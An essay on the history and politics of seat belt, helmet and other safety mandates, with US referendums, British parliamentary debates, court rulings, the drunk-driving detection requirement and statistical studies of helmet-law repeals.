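In 1978 Hart Research, a polling firm, asked a national sample how the government should protect people in cars. By two to one, respondents preferred requiring automatic protection in new cars to forcing people to wear belts, whether through a device like the interlock or through laws and fines. One would expect that preference from people who mostly didn't wear belts. Only a quarter of them said they used belts all or most of the time, and the true share was probably lower, since observers in 1979 saw about 11% of drivers wearing one.

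Opinions about the devices themselves were less firm. In 1972 Chrysler showed 270 couples a list that gave many disadvantages of airbags but few of belts, and 84% preferred belts. In an unpublished General Motors survey a year earlier, about half of respondents preferred airbags, even after hearing the price.

States had more success with rules for children. Tennessee passed the first child-seat law in 1977, and every other state had followed by 1985. Over those years the use of child seats rose from under 15% to over 50%. The Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign* suggests that this may have made belt laws for adults easier to pass. Legislators and parents did get used to the idea of police checking who was strapped in. But a child-seat law is not paternalistic towards the parent who has to obey it, and few people think a toddler should decide. As with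 helmet laws for minors, people can accept the rule for children without accepting one for adults, and child-seat laws would probably not have led much further without some other pressure.

### Elizabeth Dole's rule

The push for seat belt laws came from a dispute over airbags. The Carter administration had ordered automatic protection for all new cars in 1977, and the Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government had not justified the cancellation. Elizabeth Dole, Reagan's Secretary of Transportation, had to either justify it better or issue a new rule.

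Her July 1984 rule required carmakers to fit airbags, or belts that closed around the occupant automatically, in 10% of their 1987 models, 25% of 1988 models, 40% of 1989 models and every car from 1990. But the Secretary could cancel the requirement if, by April 1989, states containing two-thirds of the American population had passed seat belt laws. Those laws had to meet federal standards, including a fine of at least $25.

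This gave carmakers a strong reason to want belt laws. Their cars already had belts, so a law requiring people to wear them cost the companies nothing and might save them from installing airbags. Under the rule, a mandate on motorists could replace one on manufacturers, the reverse of what the public had told Hart it wanted. Nader wrote that Reagan "prefers to regulate 150 million motorists instead of 15 automobile manufacturers".

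In the 1960s, car executives complained that shoulder belts looked like spaghetti, according to *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*, by Waters, Macnabb and Brown. The industry later set up Traffic Safety Now to lobby state legislatures. Iacocca, who had moved to Chrysler, and other top executives pressed legislators to make people wear belts. "The big heaters were all over this one," an Illinois lawmaker said. Critics accused General Motors of hinting that states without a belt law might lose a chance at a new factory. The company called the accusation "absolutely ridiculous".

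The Reagan administration campaigned too. In March 1985 Dole sent a video message to a conference on belts held by the American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of mostly conservative state legislators. She told them the administration was "committed to safety policies that reflect our people's values" (*Videotape Script Prepared for Delivery by Secretary Elizabeth Hanford Dole*, 1985). This audience would have been hard to persuade that belt laws were a liberal plot. Meanwhile, the best-known advocate of car safety was warning that the laws were a trick to avoid airbags.

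New York acted first, and carmakers weren't mainly responsible. Nader recounts in *Enforcement Key to Seat Belt Law* that a coalition of doctors began the campaign, and that legislators took up belts in 1984 after failing to raise the drinking age. The bill passed the Assembly by 82 votes to 60 and the Senate by 37 to 22, even though Governor Mario Cuomo's mail was overwhelmingly against it. After that, Traffic Safety Now was the main force behind nearly every new law. Between 1984 and 1987, 31 states passed seat belt laws, and national belt use rose from 14% to 42%.

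At least eight states rejected belt laws on ideological grounds, according to Roos, and opponents in Illinois challenged theirs in court. David Hollister, who sponsored Michigan's bill, received hate mail comparing him to Hitler. One of his colleagues predicted that the government would ban smoking next, and blamed the bill on hysteria from "a corporate-controlled media". The carmakers' support for the laws gave opponents another argument. In a floor debate at the Nebraska Legislature, a senator said that there was "no concern for safety" and that the lobbying was a favour to companies that did not want to install airbags.

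The carmakers' strategy failed. Too many of the laws had fines below $25 or fell short of the federal standards in some other way, so the laws that met the standards never covered two-thirds of the population. When Traffic Safety Now closed in 1992, 93% of Americans lived under a belt law of some kind, but the companies still had to provide automatic protection. They first tried automatic belts, which were cumbersome and easy to unhook, and then turned to airbags.

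### Massachusetts votes twice

Massachusetts legislators passed a belt law in October 1985, by 77 votes to 62 in the House. The law was very mild: the fine was $15, it did not affect the driver's insurance, and police could impose it only after stopping the car for something else. Legislators also wrote into the law that it was not meant to replace the federal rule on automatic protection, because they did not want to help carmakers avoid that rule.

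The law took effect on 1 January 1986. Mental Floss' *When a Radio Host Led an Uprising Against Massachusetts's Seat Belt Law* describes how Jerry Williams, who hosted an afternoon talk show on the Boston station WRKO, attacked it from the first day. Williams had often clashed with Governor Michael Dukakis, a Democrat and the law's leading supporter. Williams told a newspaper that he and his allies buckled up themselves but objected to being "forced to do so", which is almost exactly what ABATE used to say about helmets. Robert Ford, a sign painter, founded a committee to repeal the law, and the Modified Motorcycle Association, a bikers' group, lobbied on the same side. They needed 30,754 signatures to put the law to a referendum, and within weeks they had about 44,000 valid ones. One of the organisers said they could not have found the volunteers without Williams "banging away on the radio".

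Supporters spent up to $400,000 on advertising and publicity. They recruited the ice hockey star Bobby Orr and crash survivors, and cited a state-sponsored study that found serious injuries had fallen by 23%. On 4 November 1986, voters repealed the law by 892,580 votes to 769,806, according to Massachusetts Election Statistics' *1986* page on Question 5.

That summer the law had looked safe. In a telephone survey of 1,046 adults, reported in *Repeal of the Massachusetts Seat Belt Law* (Hingson, Levenson and colleagues, 1988), 61% said they would vote to keep it. When the researchers re-interviewed the same people after the election, 15% of the supporters had changed sides, compared with 4% of the opponents. Those shifts alone would have lowered support only to about 53%, still enough to keep the law. Much of the gap between that figure and the actual result probably came from people who had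 refused to take part in the summer survey. A separate inquiry found that they were more likely to vote for repeal, perhaps because people who resent official interference are also less willing to answer surveys.

Many of the voters who repealed the law seem to have doubted that it worked. Opponents told Hingson and colleagues that it infringed personal liberty and did not reduce injuries and deaths. The libertarian think tank FEE later said that no credible opponent disputed the value of belts to the people wearing them, but that may describe libertarian writers better than it describes those voters.

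In November 1993 belt use in Massachusetts was about 32%, while the national average was 62% and 45 states had belt laws. The legislature passed a belt law again, and in February 1994 it overrode a veto by Governor William Weld, a Republican. The fine rose to $25, and police still needed another reason to stop a driver. As an incentive to motorists, insurers would have to cut bodily injury premiums by at least 5% if belt use reached 50% in the first year.

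Ford and a group called No Means No forced another referendum, but Williams did not lead the campaign this time. On Question 2 in November 1994, voters kept the law by 1,240,271 to 844,755, according to Massachusetts Election Statistics. The vote against the law was only about 5% smaller than in 1986, but the vote in favour had grown by about 470,000.

Voters in Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon also repealed belt laws by referendum in the 1980s, according to Science Serving Society, a traffic safety website. Belt laws were vulnerable when they were new, but all three states have since reinstated them, while most of the repealed helmet laws have not returned.

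### Secondary enforcement

Massachusetts has a secondary enforcement law, which means police can ticket a driver for an unfastened belt only if they had another reason to make the stop. Under primary enforcement, police can stop a driver for an unfastened belt alone. Most early laws were secondary, as a compromise to get them through the legislature. The Transportation Research Board cites a review that found no secondary belt laws outside the United States.

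Belt use was lower under the compromise. In 2002 it was 80% where enforcement was primary and 69% elsewhere. States with primary laws may have had more cautious drivers to begin with, but there is stronger evidence from states that switched from secondary to primary laws, where belt use soon rose by more than ten percentage points on average. Secondary laws also made police campaigns less effective. In trials in the 1990s, repeated waves of ticketing raised belt use by 16 to 17 points in states with primary laws and by only 5 to 6 points in the others.

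Even so, some legislatures kept secondary enforcement for decades. Insurance Journal's *Mass. House Goes in Reverse, Nixes Primary Seat Belt Law* (2006) reported that the Massachusetts House voted for a primary law by 76 to 74 in January 2006, then rejected it by 80 to 76 in May, during that year's seat belt publicity campaign. Resentment of government intrusion was part of the reason, according to Claims Journal's *Study Finds That While More in Massachusetts Buckle up, State Still Lags* (2016).

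Civil rights advocates object instead that primary enforcement invites racial profiling. An officer who wants to question a Black driver needs a lawful reason to stop the car, and an unfastened belt is an easy one to claim. The driver may struggle to disprove it, since people often unbuckle to reach for their documents. Since 1996 the Supreme Court has allowed police to stop a car for any traffic offence they observe, whatever their real motive. Supporters of primary laws can reply that police already have plenty of pretexts, such as a broken tail light, and that more Black drivers will survive crashes if more of them wear belts.

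The profiling objection has nothing to do with paternalism. Someone can think the state is right to require seat belts and still not trust the police with another reason to pull people over. The objection is therefore useful to opponents of primary laws, who can add votes from the left to those of libertarians. It is hard to say how much it mattered in any given legislature, because both groups voted the same way.

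Enforcement nevertheless became tougher. In 1987 the police in Elmira, New York, combined visible ticketing with publicity, following a model that had worked in Canada, and belt use in the city rose from 49% to 77%. North Carolina began a statewide version in 1993 under the name "Click It or Ticket", and by 2003 most states were running such campaigns with federal support, typically in May and November. The new campaigns emphasized the threat of a ticket, whereas earlier advertising had emphasized that belts save lives and had achieved very little. States also kept tightening their laws, and the number with primary enforcement rose from 17 in 2002 to 34 by 2016.

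### New Hampshire

New Hampshire, whose motto is "Live Free or Die", has never required adults to wear seat belts, though it does require people under 18 to wear them. Belt use there has levelled off at about 70%, compared with more than 90% nationally. *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom* cites an estimate that a law for adults would save 10 to 20 lives a year.

New Hampshire's 70% belt use is remarkably high for a state with no seat belt law, though people usually cite the state as a warning. In the early 1980s, before any state had such a law, only about 11% of American drivers wore belts. Most people in New Hampshire now buckle up without the threat of a fine, perhaps because they learned the habit as children or often drive in states that require it. The lack of a law evidently still matters for the other 30%.

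### Why belt laws lasted

The carmakers' lobbying explains why so many states passed belt laws within a few years. Helmet laws had no such ally, since motorcycle manufacturers stayed neutral. But the carmakers' group, Traffic Safety Now, closed in 1992, and Massachusetts voters upheld their second belt law two years later. In 1996, after airbags had killed a number of children, carmakers and insurers formed a coalition that paid for publicity and promoted primary enforcement. The coalition may have helped strengthen the laws, but few states were trying to repeal theirs by then.

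Light penalties are a weaker explanation for the laws' survival. They probably won over some reluctant legislators, and they kept confrontations with the police rare in the early years. But Massachusetts voters repealed a law with a $15 fine and secondary enforcement, and the later move to primary enforcement and ticketing campaigns did not set off a wave of repeals. Leniency may have given people time to get used to the laws.

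Habit is the most popular explanation, and there is much truth in it. National belt use rose from 49% in 1990 to 75% in 2002, so fewer people had a personal reason to want the laws gone. Fastening a belt also takes little effort, and it became easier as belts became more comfortable. The Harvard Crimson's *Vote Yes on Two* (1994) argued to Massachusetts voters that buckling up takes three seconds and was already "second nature" for most drivers. In Massachusetts, though, only about a third of people wore belts. Even if voters were more careful than the average motorist, many must have voted for a law they did not yet follow. They may have wanted a push, as Dworkin thought rational people would. They may also have noticed that 45 other states had belt laws and had suffered no serious harm from them.

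The remaining explanation is that people who dislike seat belts have no organisation like ABATE. In 1986 Williams made up for this by using his programme to recruit a thousand volunteers within a week. In 1994 Ford had much the same grievance and nearly as many voters, but no daily broadcast, and he lost. This suggests that organisation mattered but doesn't prove it, because the insurance discount and the example of other states could have produced the same result. Drivers had been as angry as motorcyclists when the interlock got in their way every morning, but their anger ended when the interlock did. ABATE was still lobbying against helmet laws decades after it had beaten the federal penalty.

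## When similar measures were and were not attacked as nannying

American motorcyclists got most helmet laws repealed, while seat belt laws survived. In Britain, opponents nearly stopped the seat belt law instead. Only two MPs objected when Parliament in 1962 gave the government power to make motorcycle helmets compulsory, but a seat belt law took about ten attempts between 1973 and 1981. The devices were the same in both countries, so whether a measure is attacked as nannying can't depend on the device alone.

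### Helmets in Britain

Weston reconstructs the British dispute from parliamentary debates, government archives and the press. In 1962 about 70% of motorcyclists already wore helmets, but more than 1,500 were dying each year. A few Labour MPs pressed the Conservative transport secretary to act, and he agreed to a power that would let the government require helmets later. Motoring associations complained and some riders wrote to their MPs, but nobody organised a campaign.

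One reason was that few MPs, and only a minority of voters, rode motorcycles. Another was that riders were mostly young, which allowed politicians to treat them as not fully competent. In 1956 the Conservative MP Gerald Nabarro had said that the government should protect people who lacked the "common sense to protect themselves". Frederick Bellenger, a Labour MP, admitted that such a law might be "grandmotherly", but thought that grandmothers knew a lot from experience.

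These speeches described all riders as youngsters, though riders had to be at least 16 and many were adults. This made a hard paternalist law sound like a soft one, although it would apply equally to a 40-year-old. Even Ronald Bell, a strongly libertarian Conservative MP who disapproved of the helmet law, later conceded that it applied overwhelmingly to the very young and that society had always accepted restrictions on children.

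The government did not use its power to require motorcycle helmets until 1973, and by then the objections were louder. About 13 MPs from both main parties condemned the new regulations, among them Bell and Enoch Powell, who thought that limiting people's choices purely for their own good was a new and important principle. They could do little, because Parliament had granted the power 11 years earlier. Outside Parliament, a motorcyclist named Fred Hill received fines for riding without a helmet and refused on principle to pay them.

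Sikh motorcyclists who wore turbans also protested and refused to pay. They won an exemption three years later, without any visible help from Bell or Powell, who both opposed immigration. The exemption is hard to justify if the helmet law is defended on social-cost grounds, because a Sikh rider's head injury costs the health service as much as anyone else's. It makes more sense if Parliament saw the helmet as protection for the rider, which he could give up for a serious enough reason. Libertarian objections were not accepted as a serious enough reason. When William Rodgers, a Labour transport secretary, suggested letting people opt out of a seat belt law on principle, colleagues concerned with criminal justice disliked making the law optional.

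### Why seat belts took longer

Manufacturers had been fitting front seat belts in new British cars since 1965, but even after intensive advertising only about 30% of drivers wore them. In 1973 the government announced a consultation on making their use compulsory, and controversy began immediately. In July 1974, when supporters tried to add a seat belt clause to a bill at the last minute, a critic objected that it would affect half the population and needed a full debate.

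The decade also mattered. Since the 1960s, Parliament had increasingly treated abortion, homosexuality and attempted suicide as private matters, and health policy relied more on advising people and leaving them to act on it. Opponents could therefore portray a seat-belt law as a relic of the days when "the gentlemen in Whitehall" knew best. Others called it "nursery legislation" or compared it to fascism.

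Parliamentary procedure also helped the opponents. Governments were weak and divided on the question, so they left it to a free vote, as they did with abortion and the death penalty. About 60% of MPs usually voted in favour, but without a government's backing a bill could run out of time. Surveys found that 60% to 75% of the public would accept a law. Britain's long delay therefore shows how long a determined minority could hold up a law, and is poor evidence that most people felt nannied.

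Weston concludes that the hostility had more to do with the era than with seat belts themselves, and that a helmet law first proposed in the 1970s would probably have met as much of it. Her evidence only partly supports this. The helmet regulations and the belt consultation both came in 1973, but the regulations got little press attention despite a row in Parliament, while belts were a national controversy for years. This suggests that the number of people affected mattered at least as much as the decade. The comparison is imperfect, though, because MPs could not easily block the helmet regulations and so had less reason to keep fighting them.

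### Two defences of the belt law

Supporters of the seat belt law argued that it was not paternalistic, and also that it was paternalistic but justified. Both arguments proved useful, although they were inconsistent with each other.

Two of the arguments that the law was not paternalistic were weak and had little success. A few supporters said that anybody who disliked seat belts was free to walk. Others made the soft paternalist argument that most people never really chose to go without a belt, because they misjudged the danger, forgot, or did not want to offend the driver by buckling up.

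Supporters had much more success when they argued about harm to others. They described the ambulance crews who had to clear up after crashes, and the wives who would have to nurse disabled husbands. Above all, they talked about the cost to the National Health Service, which was short of money throughout the 1970s. Estimates were rough, with one Labour peer putting the annual cost at £115 million in 1973 and another at about £40 million in 1974.

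The medical journal *The Lancet* worried that this argument might lead communities to ask whether they wanted to pay for avoidable injuries at all. Nicholas Ridley, a Conservative MP, called the argument "repulsive" because it broke the agreement to share costs on which the health service rested. Unlike the usual objection about mountaineers and rich food, his was that a country with a public health service has already agreed to pay for its citizens' mistakes, and should not then use the cost as a reason to control them.

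Other supporters admitted the paternalism. A Conservative peer said there were points "where you ought to nanny people for their own good". More often, supporters argued that the law took away a tiny freedom and gave a large benefit. *The Lancet* called the seat belt "a singularly effective restraint on violent forward motion". Jones and Bayer had no American example of openly paternalistic arguments working. In Britain, such arguments were at least part of the winning campaign for the belt law, but it is impossible to say how much they contributed because supporters also used the cost argument.

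Cost probably mattered more to the government. Norman Fowler, the transport secretary when the law passed in 1981, strongly opposed it and looked into alternatives such as audible reminders and airbags. But the prime minister's office wanted to reduce the burden of road injuries on public services while holding down spending, and a belt law cost the government almost nothing. Parliament voted in favour for the third time in less than two years, this time as part of a major transport bill. The law took effect in 1983.

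By then the British had been arguing about seat belts for ten years. Opponents had used long debates to delay the law, but the debates also made it familiar. Most neighbouring countries had adopted seat-belt laws, newspapers treated a British one as inevitable, and the magazine *Punch* mocked the Englishman's "inalienable right" to fly through his own windscreen. Something similar happened in Massachusetts between the referendums of 1986 and 1994. In both places, the arguments and the laws elsewhere built up over the same years, so we can't separate their effects.

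### Illinois and Yugoslavia in 1985

British opponents of the belt law complained in public, which left a record for historians, but in some countries people who dislike a law quietly ignore it. *Cultural Context and the Impact of Traffic Safety Legislation* (Hayden, 1989) compares two places where belt laws came into force in 1985: Illinois, where Hayden, an anthropologist, lived, and Yugoslavia, where he was doing other research.

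The Illinois seat belt law was mild. The maximum fine was $25, and the police announced that they would not ticket anyone for an unfastened belt unless there was another offence. Four people who were ticketed still challenged the law as unconstitutional. Hayden points out that the case must have cost far more than the fines, so the defendants were presumably fighting for a principle.

In *People v. Fries* (1969), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the state's motorcycle helmet law. Courts elsewhere had accepted the argument that a flying stone or insect might make a rider lose control and hit somebody else. But another clause of the Illinois law already required goggles or a windshield, so the judges concluded that the helmet was there only to protect the wearer's head. They called this a laudable purpose, but held that the state had no power to regulate "what is essentially a matter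 of personal safety".

Lower courts followed *Fries* and dismissed the charges against all four drivers. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed those decisions in *People v. Kohrig* (1986). It agreed with the defendants that the belt law was mainly meant to protect the people wearing the belts. But it held that a law could stand, whatever its main purpose, if legislators might reasonably have thought it would also benefit the public. Legislators had said that a minor collision could throw an unbelted driver from the controls, and that the driver could then hit someone. The defendants objected that no statistics showed this, and the court replied that the legislature did not need any. The court also accepted the argument about public costs. One sponsor had told the House that a single 26-year-old paralysed in a crash cost the state more than $800,000.

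The court overruled *Fries* where the two decisions conflicted, and the US Supreme Court dismissed an appeal, according to a letter from NHTSA. The main difference between the two rulings is that in 1969 the judges asked what the law was for, while in 1986 they asked whether legislators could have had any acceptable reason for it, a test that almost every safety law passes. The 1986 ruling answered the charge of paternalism, in the judges' view, and removed the legal obstacle to a new helmet law. But it evidently did not make legislators more willing to pass one, and Illinois is still one of the three states without a helmet law.

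Yugoslavia needed a seat-belt law more than the United States did. It reported 12 road deaths a year per 10,000 vehicles, compared with 2.6 in the United States. The fine was equivalent to about $75, and the police enforced the law strictly, even against front-seat passengers in taxis. Nobody challenged the law in court or criticised it in the press. When Hayden told Yugoslavs about the Illinois case, they found it ludicrous that anyone could regard a seat belt as a threat to personal autonomy.

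They also found it odd that anyone would want to wear a seat belt. To fool the police, drivers draped the strap over a shoulder without fastening it, though this was probably about as much trouble as buckling up. They told Hayden to do the same. When he searched for the belt in an old Mercedes, the driver didn't realize he might want to wear it and assured him that a car that old was exempt.

Hayden attributes the difference to Americans' greater respect for the law. They mostly obey a rule because it is the law, and they challenge it in court because they think laws need a justification. Yugoslavs expected little from the government, so they neither obeyed the rule nor bothered to fight it. He admits that other explanations are possible. One reader of an early draft suggested that many Europeans disliked seat belts, and that he needed to explain why people in English-speaking countries obeyed.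 In a one-party state, the absence of criticism in the press is also weak evidence of what people thought.

The comparison relies largely on personal observation. Hayden had not set out to study seat belts. He treated himself as an informant on both societies, and drew as well on newspaper coverage in Illinois and conversations in Yugoslavia, where he had spent most of his time in Serbia. He wrote in his summary that compliance was much greater in America than in Yugoslavia, but in his introduction only that it was "probably" greater. Later Illinois figures can't show which statement is right. The City of Evanston's *Seat Belt Usage* reports that 92.4% of front-seat occupants in the state wore belts in June 2024, up by more than 76 percentage points since the first survey in 1985, but the 2024 figure comes nearly 40 years later and after a switch to primary enforcement in 2003.

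Still, his account is a reason for caution in interpreting public complaints. People who loudly oppose a law as paternalistic may still obey it if they lose, and a country without such disputes may not have accepted its safety rules.

### Covid-19 mandates

Helmets and seat belts mainly protect the people who wear them. If the harm principle describes how people think, a measure that mainly protects others should not be attacked as paternalistic. James Jeffords relied on this distinction in 1989 when he contrasted helmets with vaccination. The Covid-19 pandemic tested it in 2020.

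In April 2020 federal health officials began to recommend cloth masks, mainly to stop wearers from infecting others. Many states and cities then required them. Some protesters borrowed the abortion-rights slogan "my body, my choice", treating masks as the wearer's own business. In 2021 the Republican governors of Texas and Florida, Greg Abbott and Ron DeSantis, barred school districts from requiring masks.

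Vaccine mandates were a less clear case of protecting others. In September 2021 President Biden announced that large employers would have to ensure their workers were either vaccinated or tested weekly. He said vaccination would protect people themselves as well as those around them, so his case was partly paternalistic. He also told the unvaccinated that "our patience is wearing thin". On Cornell's insult account, that remark would cause resentment even among people who accepted the medical advice. The vaccines then proved better at preventing serious illness than infection, especially once Omicron spread at the end of the year. Supporters had to rely more on the social-cost argument that hospitals could become overcrowded.

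In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked the employer rule by six votes to three, ruling that Congress had not given the workplace safety agency such broad power. On the same day it voted five to four to allow a vaccine mandate for health workers at facilities that took federal Medicare or Medicaid money. Neither decision depended on whether the rules were paternalistic. But the mandate the Court allowed was narrower and protected an obvious group of people besides the workers, their patients.

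Covid mandates show that people can see a rule as an attack on personal choice even when it protects others. They don't show how much a rule's benefit to others reduces this reaction, because other factors could also have increased opposition. People could lose their jobs under the mandates, the vaccines were new, and the parties had been fighting over the government's response since the first months of the pandemic. Protest slogans are also weak evidence of what the many opponents who never went to a protest thought.

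### The "kill switch" in new cars

A requirement for cars to detect impaired drivers is a better test, since hardly anyone defends drunk driving. Congress adopted it in the 2021 infrastructure law. Burke reports in *US House rejects effort to defund mandate on anti-drunken driving tech* that Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, pushed for it after a wrong-way drunk driver killed the Abbas family, of Northville, Michigan, on a Kentucky motorway in 2019.

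The law required NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024, with a possible three-year extension. New cars would need technology that can detect whether a driver is impaired or over the legal alcohol limit and then "prevent or limit" the car's operation. It must work without the driver having to do anything. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving at least one driver over the limit, about 30% of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). The dead include drunk drivers as well as their victims, so the rule is partly paternalistic, but its supporters mostly talk about the victims.

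Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, told The Daily Signal that it was "Big Brother technology" and a threat to the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, called it "a dystopian nightmare" in a statement to Breitbart News (*Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision to End Biden-Era Auto*). The requirement has also become associated with Joe Biden, although Congress passed it as part of a bipartisan law. Fox News, for example, gave the headline *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'* to a report by McGreevy (2026) on an attempt to repeal it.

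The name "kill switch" misleadingly suggests that the government could turn off cars by remote control. The statute does not mention remote control, and Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, had to explain to Jalopnik's readers that this was not about to happen. But the statute does call for cars that can prevent someone from driving them, so the name has some basis.

Roy and Clyde objected that the government would watch and control people who had done nothing wrong. They did not say that adults should be free to drive drunk at their own risk, so these complaints are not quite about nannying. Phyllis Schlafly used the same phrase, "Big Brother", about the ignition interlock in 1974, but she could add that people who don't wear seat belts endanger only themselves. Opponents of the new technology can't say that about drunk drivers, so they emphasise privacy, cost,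 due process and the risk of mistakes.

The last of these is a serious problem. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions or tens of millions of errors annually, some of which would stop sober people from driving. One error per thousand trips would be about 227 million errors, so the agency was either being cautious or counting differently. It knows of no technology that comes close to 99.9% accuracy. It also says that stopping a car in a traffic lane could itself be dangerous.

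NHTSA supports state laws that make convicted drunk drivers use a breath-testing device to start their cars. Those laws restrict people who have already put others at risk. A detector in every new car would mostly monitor people who never drive drunk, and the danger other drivers pose is a weaker reason for restricting them. So a measure meant to prevent harm to others may satisfy the harm principle and still seem unfair to most of the people it affects.

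Even so, Congress has so far kept the requirement. In November 2023 the House voted 229 to 201 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to cut off its funding. The amendment had the votes of 199 Republicans and two Democrats (The Federalist, 2023). Massie tried again on 22 January 2026 and lost by 268 to 164 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). This time 57 Republicans voted against him (Ratchet+Wrench, *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House*), compared with 19 in 2023. The requirement thus gained Republican support despite the "kill switch" label.

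One reason may be that victims of drunk driving have an organisation. CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles* partly credits the margin to Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which had campaigned for 15 years. In Pennsylvania, no group of motorcyclists came to the Capitol to defend the helmet law that protected them. A rule that protects people from others is easier to defend politically because its beneficiaries know who they are, and bereaved families will speak for it in Washington. Third-party harm may therefore help a measure more by bringing it allies than by answering the charge of paternalism.

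Later in 2026, opponents of the requirement failed in one House committee and then succeeded in another. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250* reports that in May the transportation committee rejected a proposal by Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, to repeal the requirement, by 37 votes to 27. Some members may have voted no because the subject belonged to a different committee. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a transport and housing bill that would block money for developing the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026). MADD's chief executive called the outcome "a victory for years of inaccurate claims". The vote was on the whole bill, so it does not show how many members wanted to stop the rule itself.

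NHTSA has missed its deadline. In January 2024 it asked the public for information that might help it write a rule. NHTSA (2024) reported more than 18,000 comments, but the agency's 2026 report counts just over 3,000 unique ones, so most were presumably copies of form letters. The 2026 report sets no date for a rule. *Kill-Switch Update* (Fix, 2026), a hostile article for Blaze Media, reports that the agency had not formally proposed one as of 24 October. The agency is considering a milder approach of telling car buyers which models have the technology.

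All the votes so far have therefore been about a device that nobody yet has in their car. The ignition interlock was also a product mandate with a good purpose, and Congress abolished it once ordinary drivers had to use it. The impaired-driving rule has a better justification and better-organised supporters, but they have not yet had to defend it to sober constituents whose cars won't start.

### How far the comparisons go

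Judging by these cases, opposition to a measure seems to depend less on how paternalistic it is than on how many people it inconveniences, whether they can see themselves as the problem, and whether anyone is organised to fight over it. British helmet and seat belt laws were equally paternalistic, but the belt laws caused far more trouble. Some measures were attacked even though they protected other people.

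Two British laws, one informal comparison between Illinois and Yugoslavia, and two recent American disputes are thin evidence for that conclusion, and no two of the cases differ in only one respect. The American disputes are also well known because people fought over them, so a list of famous controversies will exaggerate how often measures that protect others meet resistance. Laws against drunk driving also protect others, for example, and few Americans call them tyranny.

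## State statistics on deaths and on what predicts helmet laws

Pennsylvania had 134 motorcyclist deaths in 2002, the last full year of its universal helmet law, and 205 in 2005, a rise of 53%. But deaths were rising in most of the country. *Sturdy Inference* (Fowles and Loeb, 2016) reports that the national total fell from 5,144 in 1980 to 2,116 in 1997, then climbed to 5,312 in 2008. The second wave of repeals began at that low point in 1997, so deaths would probably have risen afterwards in most of the states that repealed their laws, even without repeal.

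### What staggered laws make possible

States changed their laws in different years, so researchers can use the states that left theirs alone as a comparison. Suppose deaths rise by 30% in a state that repeals its law and by 16% over the same years elsewhere. Dividing 1.30 by 1.16 gives 1.12, which suggests that repeal raised deaths by about 12%. A panel study makes this comparison for all states and years at once, with an equation of roughly this form:

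death rate = state effect + year effect + γ × law + other factors + error

The state effect covers lasting differences between states, such as Florida's long riding season. The year effect covers changes that occurred in every state at once, such as a national rise in the popularity of motorcycles. "Law" equals 1 when a state has a universal helmet law and 0 otherwise, and γ is the estimated effect of having one.

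The method works only if deaths in the repealing states would otherwise have followed the national trend, which may be false. If motorcycling grows unusually fast in one state, deaths will rise there anyway, and riders' groups will have more members to lobby for repeal. The growth would then cause both the repeal and the extra deaths, but the estimate would attribute all of those deaths to the repeal. The estimate can also be wrong if the effect of repeal builds up over several years, because states that repealed early serve as comparisons for those that repealed later.

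*Motorcycle safety and the repeal of universal helmet laws* (Houston and Richardson, 2007), the best-known study of this kind, used data from every state and the District of Columbia for 1975 to 2004. Universal laws were associated with death rates 11.1% lower than in states with no helmet law. Rates under partial laws did not differ significantly from rates with no law. In the six states that had recently repealed universal laws, the death rate rose by 12.2% more than it would have otherwise, or 615 additional deaths since 1997.

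The evidence from single states is less clear. Florida's repeal took effect on 1 July 2000. Stolzenberg and D'Alessio (2003), in *Born to Be Wild*, compared the 174 months before it with the 18 months after, using riders under 21, who still had to wear helmets, as a control. They found no statistically significant rise in deaths or serious injuries per registered motorcycle, and concluded that legislators should consider revising or repealing such laws. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence. They estimated that deaths rose by about 14%, with a margin of error from a fall of 3% to a rise of 35%. That fits Houston and Richardson's 12% at least as well as it fits no effect. Stolzenberg and D'Alessio themselves warned that Florida had few deaths in any one month and that a longer period might be needed.

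Louisiana repealed its helmet law and restored it five years later. *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries* (Olsen, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) reports that deaths rose after the repeal, but that the death rate did not return to its old level once the law was back. If the law had been the only thing that changed, restoring it should have reversed the rise, so some of the rise probably had other causes.

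The evidence from Michigan is clearer on injuries. Carter, Buckley and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of Michigan's partial repeal of the universal motorcycle helmet law*, linked police crash reports to hospital trauma records for the year before and the year after the April 2012 repeal. IIHS, which had a researcher on that study, reports that head injuries and neurological interventions increased, and that the average insurance payment for a motorcyclist's injuries rose by 40%.

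### Did more people ride?

Riders' groups reasonably argue, in reply to all these figures, that more people ride once helmets are optional. More riding means more deaths even if each trip is as safe as before.

A hypothetical state has 100,000 registered motorcycles and 60 deaths a year, or 6 deaths per 10,000 motorcycles. After it repeals its helmet law, deaths rise by 30% to 78, and registrations rise by 20% to 120,000. The rate is then 6.5 per 10,000, an increase of about 8%. If each motorcycle also covers 8% more miles, the rate per mile is almost unchanged.

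Houston and Richardson measured deaths per registered motorcycle, which accounts for growth in registrations. Reason's *Motorcycle Helmet Laws Save Lives, but Not Very Many* pointed out that this measure doesn't account for miles ridden. After a repeal, people who hate helmets might ride farther, and others might return to motorcycling out of shape and out of practice.

The riders are evidently right that helmet laws affect how much people ride. *Mandatory Helmet Legislation as a Policy Tool for Reducing Motorcycle Fatalities* (Lee, 2016) groups earlier estimates by the denominator each study used to calculate death rates. A 2008 study by Houston and Richardson used two, and found that universal laws were associated with about 15% to 22% fewer deaths per registered motorcycle and 29% to 33% fewer per head of population. For both to be true, people must register roughly 15% fewer motorcycles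 when they have to wear helmets.

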